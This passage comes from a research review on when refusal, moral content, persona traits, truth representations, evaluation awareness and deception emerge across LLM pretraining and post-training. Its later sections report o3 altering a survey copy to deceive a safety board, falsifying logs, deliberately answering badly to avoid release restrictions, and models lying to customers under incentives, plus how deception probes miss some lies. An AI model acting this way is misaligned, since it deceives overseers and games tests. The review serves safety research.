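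Refusal can appear without SFT. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO directly to the base version of Llama-3-8B, and the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 50% to 17%, the same as with SFT. But DPO failed three times in the project behind *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian Portuguese model. In one attempt, the training scores were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

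A likely reason is that DPO rewards a refusal for gaining probability relative to the harmful reply. If the refusal starts at one in a million, it can become a thousand times more likely and still almost never appear. Llama-3-8B already refused often, so a much smaller relative increase could noticeably raise its refusal rate. Pretraining can also create differences that don't show until DPO. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that had seen different data at the end of pretraining refused about equally often after SFT, then diverged under DPO.

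### Moral content forms first

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral content in OLMo-3 7B. For moral content, the study took the average difference in activations between moral and neutral texts from each of three sources: short stories about everyday actions, fables and the ETHICS benchmark. The three resulting directions span what the study calls the moral subspace, which it tracked through 25 checkpoints of pretraining and post-training. For refusal, it compared the direction in the post-trained model with a precursor estimated from the same requests in the base model.

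| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Moral subspace: step 1,000 and the end of pretraining | 0.869 |
| Moral subspace: last pretraining checkpoints and the end of pretraining | 0.999 |
| Moral subspace: before and after SFT | 0.757 |
| Refusal: base model's forerunner and post-trained direction | 0.155 |

The moral subspace was close to its final pretrained form by step 1,000, when probes could first detect moral words in OLMo-2. SFT then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and it stayed there through DPO and reinforcement learning.

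Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.012, but this is too low a baseline for judging the forerunner's 0.155. Activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, which makes even unrelated directions overlap. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations, and 95% of their cosines were below 0.070. The forerunner's cosine is about twice that, so the base model does contain something related to later refusal, though the relation is weak. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since estimates from different halves of the 800 requests agreed almost perfectly.

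The forerunner also did not move closer to the later direction. Across 13 checkpoints from the third stage of pretraining, it converged to its final form while its cosine similarity with the later direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. These checkpoints cover only late pretraining, so they don't show when the forerunner first appeared.

The paper overstates the difference by contrasting 0.155 with 0.999. The 0.155 compares a base model with a post-trained one, while the 0.999 compares pretraining checkpoints with each other. The base-to-post-trained figure for moral content is 0.757, which is still far above 0.155. Post-training rotated the moral subspace, but it largely replaced whatever separated harmful from harmless requests at the start of a reply.

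### Harm or morality in general?

A model that knows much about morality before it learns to refuse might draw on all of that knowledge when it refuses, or only on part of it. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Swapping activations between the requests in a pair shifts the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped only the part of the activations that lies within a given number of moral directions, and measured how much of the full shift remained.

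| Moral directions swapped | Share of the shift in judgment | Share of the shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Judgment kept drawing on more moral content, but refusal levelled off at about a quarter. A single direction for harm gave 0.33. In OLMo-3, refusal seems to respond to harm and hardly at all to other moral content, and about three quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral subspace. The sample is small, and the study's confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so the plateau in the refusal column is better evidence than the size of the gap.

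In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal drew on moral content broadly. The moral subspace carried 0.85 of the shift in refusal and 0.79 of the shift in judgment, compared with 0.59 for harm alone. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with too few pairs to decide. Evidence from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B links refusal to harm, but it is only correlational. Refusal therefore seems to respond to different content in different models. The post-training data could explain this, but the models also differ in design and pretraining.

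### Base models that already refuse

The OLMo results suggest that refusal comes almost entirely from post-training. However, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) argued that pretraining already teaches models to refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *SafeEvo* also found refusals in base models.

| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Study |
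|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 13% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |

These refusals are selective. Kissane and colleagues report that the three models in the last row refused only 3% of harmless requests, the same rate as their chat versions.

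The training text is part of the explanation. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the web has contained many examples of chatbots refusing requests, and some developers put instructions and model-written text into pretraining. But LLaMA 1 was trained on older text and still refused about half the time. Its refusals were often short and blunt, or were statements that it didn't understand the request. People online often write that they can't help because they don't know how, and a model that predicts text will produce similar replies.

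A base model's refusals also depend on which character the prompt leads it to write. The 13% for Pythia comes from a prompt with only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often incompetently.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Du and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a list that includes "I can't" and "I don't", so a reply admitting ignorance could count. The rates for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by more than a factor of two, although the models are closely related. Differences in requests, prompts and scoring probably account for much of that gap.

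### Do refusal directions carry over?

We can't tell from the refusal rates whether base and post-trained models refuse by the same means. Du and colleagues took refusal directions from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B (the base model, Ai2's Tulu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model) and added them to the activations while the models handled harmless requests. The table shows how often each then refused.

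| Direction added | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| from the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| from the SFT model | not tested | 100% | 98% |
| from the Instruct model | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The base direction hardly worked in the Instruct model. It did work in the SFT model, but Du and colleagues suspect that this model was easy to push into refusing. The SFT model's refusals of harmful requests also did not depend on the base direction. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions carry over from base to post-trained models only to a limited extent. The SFT direction worked almost perfectly in the Instruct model, even though a different organisation had post-trained that model.

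Kissane and colleagues believe that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Du and colleagues tested the same two models and again found little carry-over, so the choice of models can't explain this disagreement. Kissane and colleagues added the chat model's direction to the base model, which then refused far more often, whereas Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to the chat model.

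Both results make sense if a base model can already turn a certain internal signal into a refusal, but harmful requests produce little of that signal before post-training. In that case, the chat model's direction supplies the signal, while the base model's direction consists mostly of other differences between harmful and harmless requests. We would then expect the cosine between them to be small but above chance, as the measured 0.155 is. Some of the mismatch may also come from where the directions were read. For Llama, Du and colleagues read the base direction four tokens from the end of the prompt and the Instruct direction at the last token.

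Yu and colleagues searched each of three base models for a small set of neurons that would make the model refuse harmful requests when the other neurons of that type were switched off. In each model they found a set, under 1% of the neurons of that type, with which the model refused every time. They concluded that weak refusal circuits exist before post-training. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama-3-8B, the circuit changed gradually, and after several checkpoints it still overlapped with the original by about 60%.

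This is weaker evidence than it seems. The search optimised its selection to produce refusals, and such searches can find a working bigram subnetwork even among random parameters. Each search during SFT also started from the circuit the previous search had found, which makes overlap more likely. Circuits found by independent searches at a single checkpoint overlapped by only 26%.

### Refusing because of a word

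A model that had learned to refuse from surface cues would refuse some harmless requests that contain an alarming word, and this happens often. Yu and colleagues report that SFT on refusals raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 0.8% to 18.8% on the harmless questions in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 5.2% to 28.4%.

The low starting rate for Llama-3-8B is surprising, because the base model already refused 48% of harmful requests on another test. Its refusals were apparently more selective than those it learned in SFT. If refusal always began as a reaction to single words and became more selective later, we would expect the opposite order.

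Kim and Kim showed that the wording of the training replies affects how much a model relies on such cues. They kept the requests the same and rewrote the replies to the harmful ones, separating the stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") from the reasons for it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training reply to harmful requests | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
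|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 2% | 60% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 80% |

The model trained with the stock refusal first declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons only gave instructions. Training on reasons only made the model slightly less safe, as it answered 6% of a second set of harmful requests instead of 2%.

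The same stock refusal fits every harmful request, so a model can predict it from an alarming word alone. But to explain why counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to work out what the user is asking for. If ordinary training requests rarely contain words like "shoot" or "blow up", those words predict refusal almost perfectly, and the model has little error left from which to learn context. For the same reason, networks ignored the vehicle in a picture when they could classify the picture by its digit.

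Neutral phrasing can also cue refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful words from harmful training requests, leaving phrasing that could appear in any request for instructions. The harmless requests that models refused were closer to this leftover phrasing in activation space than the harmless requests they answered.

The opposite mistake also occurs. Reblitz-Richardson tested models on similarly worded requests whose purposes grew more harmful, from budgeting a salary to laundering money. OLMo-3 refused 17% of the most harmful versions, while Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten.

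This evidence shows that finished models rely on surface cues, but not that they learn these cues before they learn to use context. A direct test would count refusals of harmless requests at closely spaced checkpoints during SFT. If models learn simple cues first, the count should rise early and then fall.

### When developers stop training for refusal

Any onset of refusal also depends on what developers want a model to do. OpenAI trained its o3 model to either answer or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. o3 answered a technical question about fireworks in neutral wording, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. SFT teaches the model three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without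 dangerous detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general answer might earn 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training on otherwise identical models. Safety improved on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and stayed about the same on clearly malicious ones. Safe replies to malicious requests became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

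Such a model may never show a clear onset of refusal. A list of stock phrases would miss many of its safe replies, just as it would miss those of Kim and Kim's models that gave only reasons. It is also unclear where a partial answer would fall along a direction that separates refused from answered requests. Researchers would have to grade the content of replies at each checkpoint. One useful measure would be how harmful the unsafe replies are. On questions related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5.

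When refusal appears depends mainly on when developers choose to train it, so it has no natural place in the order of learning, unlike word frequencies or word pairs. A model can represent harm early because doing so helps it predict text, but it learns to refuse only to the extent that its training data contain refusals. For most models, such examples are rare until post-training. Developers could presumably make refusal appear much earlier by including them in pretraining.

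## When do character traits, truth and signs of deception take shape?

Pretraining text contains few refusals but many cruel, flattering and funny characters. Representing these traits helps a model predict what such characters say next, so it could learn them long before it is trained as an assistant. Representing whether a text is reliable may also help, since a text with one false claim could well contain another. Deception is harder to trace through training, partly because the word covers several different things.

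### Character traits in a base model

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for finished assistants, partly as a way to monitor fine-tuning. They instructed an assistant to show a trait, such as cruelty, and recorded how its activations changed. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a fictional character instead. For the trait they call "evil", the procedure was:

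1. The model reads a description of Alex, who either enjoys causing harm or is devoted to helping people. The text breaks off at the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model continues it.
2. A second language model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence. The researchers keep only coherent continuations that fit the description.
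3. They average the activations over the words the model wrote, and subtract the average for the kind Alex from the average for the evil one.

To test a vector, they added it to the activations while the model continued new situations, this time with no description of Alex's character:

new activations = old activations + c × typical length of the activations × (vector / its length)

With c = 0.5, the push is half as long as a typical activation. The vector's effect is how much the push raises the trait score.

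The study covered 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. At the two earliest checkpoints, after 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, the model wrote too little usable text to build a vector from. The method first worked after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form a little earlier in other models, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

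By 21 billion tokens the effect was easy to see. Given a sentence to continue about how Alex deals with business competitors, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that he killed his competitors. Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the continuations had almost no effect.

Some of the average effects were modest. In the final pretrained model, the evil vector raised the score by an average of 11 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 27, so most continuations probably stayed harmless while a few became very cruel.

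Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed two more vectors for evil, one from dialogues and one from short stories. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector also worked on the other kinds of text. Evil therefore has several related directions, and an onset for "evil" is the onset of one of them.

### Do common and simple traits come first?

The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector had nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour could barely be steered even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil develops earlier because it is shallow and widespread online, while humour requires an understanding of context that the model is still acquiring.

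This order fits the general pattern of learning, but four traits are too few to establish it. If the order were random, evil would come first and humour last one time in twelve. The researchers also did not count how often each trait occurs in the training data, so the claim that evil is more common than humour or rudeness is an assumption. The explanation also combines frequency with simplicity, so it can't show which of them matters.

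Some of the gap may come from the measurements. To keep the text coherent, the researchers steered less strongly towards humour (c = 0.3) than towards the other traits (c = 0.5), and at a different layer. When they repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, humour was easier to steer than in OLMo-3. Humour may therefore emerge late only in one model or setting.

Evil may also be easier than humor to produce with single words. A vector that only made "kill" and "hurt" more likely would raise the evil score, but no short list of words makes a text funny. If the early evil vector works this way, it reflects a surface cue more than a character. One test is whether the vector still has an effect when the model cannot use violent words.

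The method also needs a model that can write coherent text, so it can't detect traits that the model represents before then. The onset times are therefore upper bounds, although the paper calls them lower bounds. The vectors existed by 13 billion tokens and may have existed earlier. Reblitz-Richardson's results make an earlier onset likely, because the moral subspace of OLMo-3 7B was close to its final pretrained form at step 1,000 (about 4.2 billion tokens), a checkpoint at which persona extraction failed. Researchers could look for earlier onsets by having early checkpoints read text about cruel and kind characters instead of writing it.

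### What post-training keeps

Vectors from early checkpoints also worked in the finished OLMo-3 assistant, though later ones worked better. This is surprising because the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That similarity is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the vectors still pointed in largely different directions. The directions changed fastest early in training and then settled.

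Among the continuations used to compute the evil vector, a growing share showed sadism, or harm for pleasure, although harm as a means to an end remained common throughout. This share also grew in Apertus. One form of sycophancy, in which the model avoids addressing a problem directly, declined only in OLMo-3.

Post-training changed how easily the vectors could steer the model. After SFT, only the impolite vector had a weaker effect, perhaps because the example answers are polite. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened after DPO, and RLVR changed little. A weaker effect means that the model is harder to steer towards a trait, but it may still show the trait just as much without steering.

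Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a finished model still responds to directions that formed early. It doesn't show that the assistant's ordinary character consists of those directions. One exception is that evil vectors from before Apertus had seen 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Still, traits seem to carry over better than refusal did in Llama-3.1-8B, where a refusal direction from the base model hardly worked in Meta's assistant.

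### From facts to truth

In many finished models, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, even across unrelated subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that next-token prediction produces this separation because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that detects an error can then treat later statements in the text as less likely to be true.

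They tested the idea with small transformers and artificial texts of four words. Suppose each text names two countries, each followed by a capital. In 99% of texts both capitals are right, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In the other 1%, both are random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". If there are 512 countries and 512 capitals, all equally common, one can work out the lowest possible loss on the last word:

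| What the model uses | Words that interact | Loss on the last word |
|---|---|---|
| How common each capital is | 1 | 6.24 |
| Which capital belongs to which country | 2 | 0.12 |
| The same, and whether the first statement was right | 4 | 0.06 |

Each fact is a second-order statistic because it links a country to a capital. Truth is useful only through a fourth-order statistic, because whether "Paris" is right depends on "France", and that information helps only when applied to a second country and capital. Single words don't indicate whether a text is false, since every capital is equally common in true and false texts. Word pairs are enough to learn the facts but don't connect one statement to the other, and three-word statistics add nothing.

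The transformers memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point, they expected the right capital even after an obviously false first statement. A direction for truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the transformers became less confident in the memorised answer when the first statement was false.

The delay has at least three possible causes, which the experiment can't separate. The second step involves more interacting words, it lowers the loss about a hundred times less than the first, and the model can't detect a wrong capital until it has learned the right one. When Ravfogel and colleagues made false texts even rarer, the truth direction took longer to appear, so the strength of the signal affects the delay at least somewhat.

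Ravfogel and colleagues worked out where the direction comes from in a simplified one-layer model. "France" adds a signal for Paris, the expected capital, and the capital that actually follows subtracts a signal for itself. The signals cancel if the two capitals match; otherwise both remain and make the activations longer. Transformers then normalise activations, rescaling them to a standard length. Suppose the rest of the activations and each leftover signal all have length 1. After a true statement the total length is 1, and normalisation changes nothing. After a false one it is √3, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the activations to length 0.58. A linear probe can detect this difference, and the shrinking also makes the next prediction less confident. They proved that, without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false statements in this model.

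### Truth in real language models

Small transformers with a more standard design went through the same two steps on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts in English. However, the training data again paired true statements with true ones and false ones with false ones, and each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

The evidence that false claims cluster together in ordinary text is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels reflect what the article reports, not whether the report is true. In "nobody was killed", the killing is marked as not having happened, even if the sentence is true. The result therefore shows that denials cluster within articles,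 but not that false claims do.

Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. When a factual sentence followed two false ones, the right answer was about 4.5 times less likely than when it followed two true ones. Pushing the activations towards the "true" side made the right answer more likely again.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the two steps occur in real pretraining by following Pythia 6.9B. They gave it facts to complete after statements that were either all true or all false. In the table, the probe score is the chance that a probe ranks a true context above a false one (the AUROC). Guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how much less certain the model is after false statements.

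| Step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The three measures mostly rise together, although the paper describes a pattern resembling the two phases. By step 20,000, each had covered between 69% and 77% of the distance to its final value. At step 3,000, the extra uncertainty was closer to its final value than the memorising was. There is therefore little sign that this model learns truth after it learns facts.

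The averages could hide such an order. If a model learns thousands of facts at different times and starts to use each one to judge reliability soon afterwards, both curves will rise smoothly. Researchers could check this by grouping facts according to when the model learned them. In Pythia, the truth direction became clearer gradually from layer to layer, and there was also no sign that normalisation creates it.

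In all these experiments, "true" means consistent with most statements on the subject in the training data. A direction formed this way would probably represent a widespread misconception as true.

### Telling a test from real use

A model that can tell when someone is testing it could behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Recognising a test is usually called *evaluation awareness*, a term that covers what a model represents, what it says and how it acts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied what the 7B and 32B OLMo-3 models represent and say. It compared the base models with the versions after SFT and DPO and with the final reasoning models, Think.

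To study what the models represent, they reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was talking to a user or an evaluator, and the average difference in activations gave a direction. They then tested whether this direction could separate real chatbot conversations from questions in a published honesty test. The separation was better than chance in the base models, improved after SFT and changed little after that. The direction was almost identical in the three post-trained versions (cosines of at least 0.998), but its cosine with the base direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

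Some of the separation may come from other differences between the two sets of test prompts, such as topic and style. The pairs used to define the direction avoid this problem. Picking the best of many layers also makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

For what the models say, another language model read 3,000 answers from each version and looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested:

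| Stage | Any sign, 7B | Any sign, 32B | Clear sign, 7B | Clear sign, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that after SFT, models more often mention being tested, but the increase consists entirely of weak or ambiguous signs. Clear signs were rare throughout and slightly more common in the base models.

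A model's internal representations also hardly predict its output. Across prompts, the correlation between the two was below 0.19, and in most models it was no better than for a random direction. Yet pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side made tests come up more often in the output. This effect grew from stage to stage in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it was strongest in the base version, despite the paper's general statement that it grows with training. Because the score was based on generated text, the experiment doesn't show whether the models would act differently.

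In *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) studied the model's words and actions together. They gave 444 harmful requests to checkpoints of the 32B model and searched its written reasoning for suspicion that it was being tested. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning expressed this suspicion. The rate was much higher during SFT, fell sharply at DPO and rose by about half during RLVR.

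The first rise occurred because OLMo learned to mention tests by imitating the SFT data. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the example answers, and 21% of those on safety prompts mention a possible test. The fall at DPO is harder to explain, because the preferred answers mention tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%). Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is still lower than in the SFT data. But a reader of their post pointed out that DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred from rejected answers, so it should have raised the rate.

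Heidari and colleagues found no such clear fall at the DPO stage. They used questions that put pressure on a model's honesty, while Bharadwaj and Kirk used harmful requests. When a request is harmful, suspecting a test is often close to suspecting that the user is trying to trick the model.

Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same question with and without the suspicion to see whether it affects behaviour. The difference in refusal rates seemed to grow during RLVR but varied a lot between checkpoints, and it showed no clear trend during SFT. Even a stable difference would not prove that the suspicion causes the refusal, since reasoning that dwells on the dangers of a request could produce both.

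OLMo-3 thus forms a representation of testing first and starts to mention tests once its training data contain such mentions. Whether this affects its behaviour is uncertain. Reinforcement learning can also make a model mention tests more often without examples to imitate. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6% during this period, although the training did not include such tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, quotes a similar observation from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5.

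### What counts as deception?

A model could learn what deception is, learn to deceive when instructed, and learn to deceive under an incentive at quite different points in training. Suppose a chatbot answers for a shop that owes a customer a refund. The model may correctly label an invented rule against refunds as a lie, and this knowledge of deception helps it predict text. Inventing such a rule when the shop tells it to requires the ability to follow instructions. Inventing one when the shop has only mentioned that refunds are expensive requires a tendency to put the incentive above honesty.

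*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured the last two in 18 finished models, using 112 customer-service cases. Before each conversation, the model had to state correctly what the customer was owed, so that ignorance could not pass for lying. These are some of the rates at which models then lied to a customer who started out distrustful:

| Model | Incentive only | Instructed to deceive |
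|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when instructed to, but only DeepSeek often lied without instruction. A low rate of instructed lying does not necessarily mean that a model cannot lie. GPT-5.5 surely could invent a refund rule and presumably declined to. If researchers measured instructed lying throughout training, the rate might rise as the model learned to follow instructions, then fall as it learned to refuse.

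A false statement that helps a model doesn't prove that the model lied to get that benefit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade without admitting it, though nothing in it aims to mislead anyone.

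Shkolnikov proposes looking at the probabilities a model gives to each answer, rather than the answer it produces, and comparing two false answers. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while admitting to one that never happened brings no gain. If the model favours only the useful falsehood, it is probably responding to the benefit. Even then, the strategy may come from the prompt or from imitated text, so the model may not have developed it independently.

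### Deception across checkpoints

No published study seems to follow any of these three kinds of deception through pretraining. The persona results come closest for knowledge of deception. The "sycophantic" Alex tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth, and OLMo-3 could write such a character within the first 1% of pretraining. But a model that can write a dishonest character may not be able to recognise a lie, and neither ability shows that it would deceive a user.

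The study of o3 tracks deceptive actions during part of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets, then must give a copy to a safety board that rejects answers it considers power-seeking. The model can deceive the board by changing the copy. The rate of such misconduct fluctuated during training but ended close to where it started, even as the model reasoned more and more about oversight. The tendency must therefore have begun before the first checkpoint studied. In many of the other tests, misconduct either rose or stayed high.

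Training between the end of this period and the released model reduced how often o3 falsified a log from 95.2% of attempts to 0.7%. But in a test where high scores would block its release, misconduct such as deliberately answering badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not tell whether the improvement in the log test meant that the model had become more honest or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

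Detecting deception from a model's activations would avoid relying on what it writes, but no single direction seems to cover all lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples of lying and tested them on other kinds of lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At the deeper of two layers, a standard linear probe scored 0.84 when the model lied about whether it was human. When the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, the probe scored 0.13, so it usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question, scored between 0.82 and 1.00. Researchers who followed a single "deception direction" through training could therefore identify when one kind of lie emerges but miss the others.

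Early checkpoints pose another problem, because a model at that stage makes many false statements out of ignorance. Researchers would have to confirm at every checkpoint that it knows the truth. They should also compare checkpoints on the same cases, since the model will know the answer to more of them as training goes on. Post-training would be easier to study first. The finished OLMo-3 7B entered a false waiting time in most attempts at Reblitz-Richardson's hospital scenario, after judging that an employee should report the true one. Ai2 has released the versions before and after each stage, so running the scenario on all of them would show whether SFT, DPO or RLVR introduced this behaviour.

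## Could developers monitor training by watching for expected stages?

Running a scenario like the hospital one at every checkpoint would take a lot of computing time and reveal a problem only once the model misbehaves. Developers would use less computing time if they knew which stages a normal run goes through, watched for them inside the network, and tested behaviour only when a run departed from the forecast. Most of the evidence on whether this could work comes from fine-tuning, where runs are short enough to repeat many times.

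### The proposal

In July 2023, the post *Towards Developmental Interpretability* set out a research plan of this kind. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by following its growth from the embryo. The post proposed understanding a network by studying its phase transitions one at a time. These are the points in training where the network's internal structure changes abruptly, and the formation of induction heads was one of the post's two main examples. Most interpretability research instead analyzes networks after training.

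Transitions should be easy to find because some measurable quantity, perhaps the local learning coefficient, changes sharply during them. The same transitions may also recur in many networks. They matter for safety because developers can extrapolate from recent checkpoints while a network changes slowly, but not when it changes abruptly. The plan's modest aim was to find out when a structural change happens and which weights it involves, so that evaluators know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could prevent a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort the run.

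The post also listed ways the plan could fail. Most important structures might form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent to sort through. A single transition might involve so much of the network that it would be as hard to analyse as the whole. The structures might also be so isolated from each other that understanding each one would not be enough to understand the network. The evidence on gradual formation is mixed. Induction heads and syntactic attention appear within narrow windows of training, but the truth direction in Pythia showed no clear jump, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe persona vectors as forming gradually.

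Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict, intervene in and eventually design training. They point out that developers can already use scaling laws to forecast a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Labs use this forecast to notice early when a run goes wrong. For more specific behaviours, the closest equivalent is research on memorisation. Partly trained copies of a large model are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are, though they are not yet good enough. So the early part of a run gives some information about its end that other runs don't.

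Designing training to produce a chosen property is much further off. For example, developers currently have no way to calculate how many pictures of women a training set needs for an image generator to show women in a given profession at a chosen rate. Biderman and colleagues also warn that one can forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it. Such a forecast might fail unexpectedly when the training recipe changes.

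### Five properties over 360 checkpoints

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to follow safety-relevant properties through pretraining. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and 360 published checkpoints. At each checkpoint they trained a linear probe on each of the 32 layers, for a total of 11,520 probes per property.

| Property | What the probe had to tell apart |
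|---|---|
| Reliability | true and false answers |
| Toxicity | toxic and non-toxic statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | text that does or doesn't respect privacy |
| Fairness | stereotyped and other sentences |
| Robustness | normal sentences and copies with 5% of letters switched between upper and lower case |

Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated until the end. Developers could check for the early rise, but they would have little to watch for afterwards, since a later fluctuation could be a real change or noise. High accuracy can also mean very little, because a probe can pass the robustness test just by detecting capital letters in odd places.

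Qian and colleagues then took a direction for truthfulness from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction from the chat model itself. The base model had formed a usable representation of truthfulness long before chat training, yet without the added direction the chat model still gave mostly untruthful answers on this test. Persona vectors from early pretraining also work in finished models. If nearly every model learns to represent honesty and cruelty early on, a monitor has to track how strongly each trait is active, because the presence of the representation alone doesn't indicate a problem.

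### A sharp turn during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case because researchers can produce it on purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. If such a broad change comes with a sharp internal transition, a monitor should be able to detect it.

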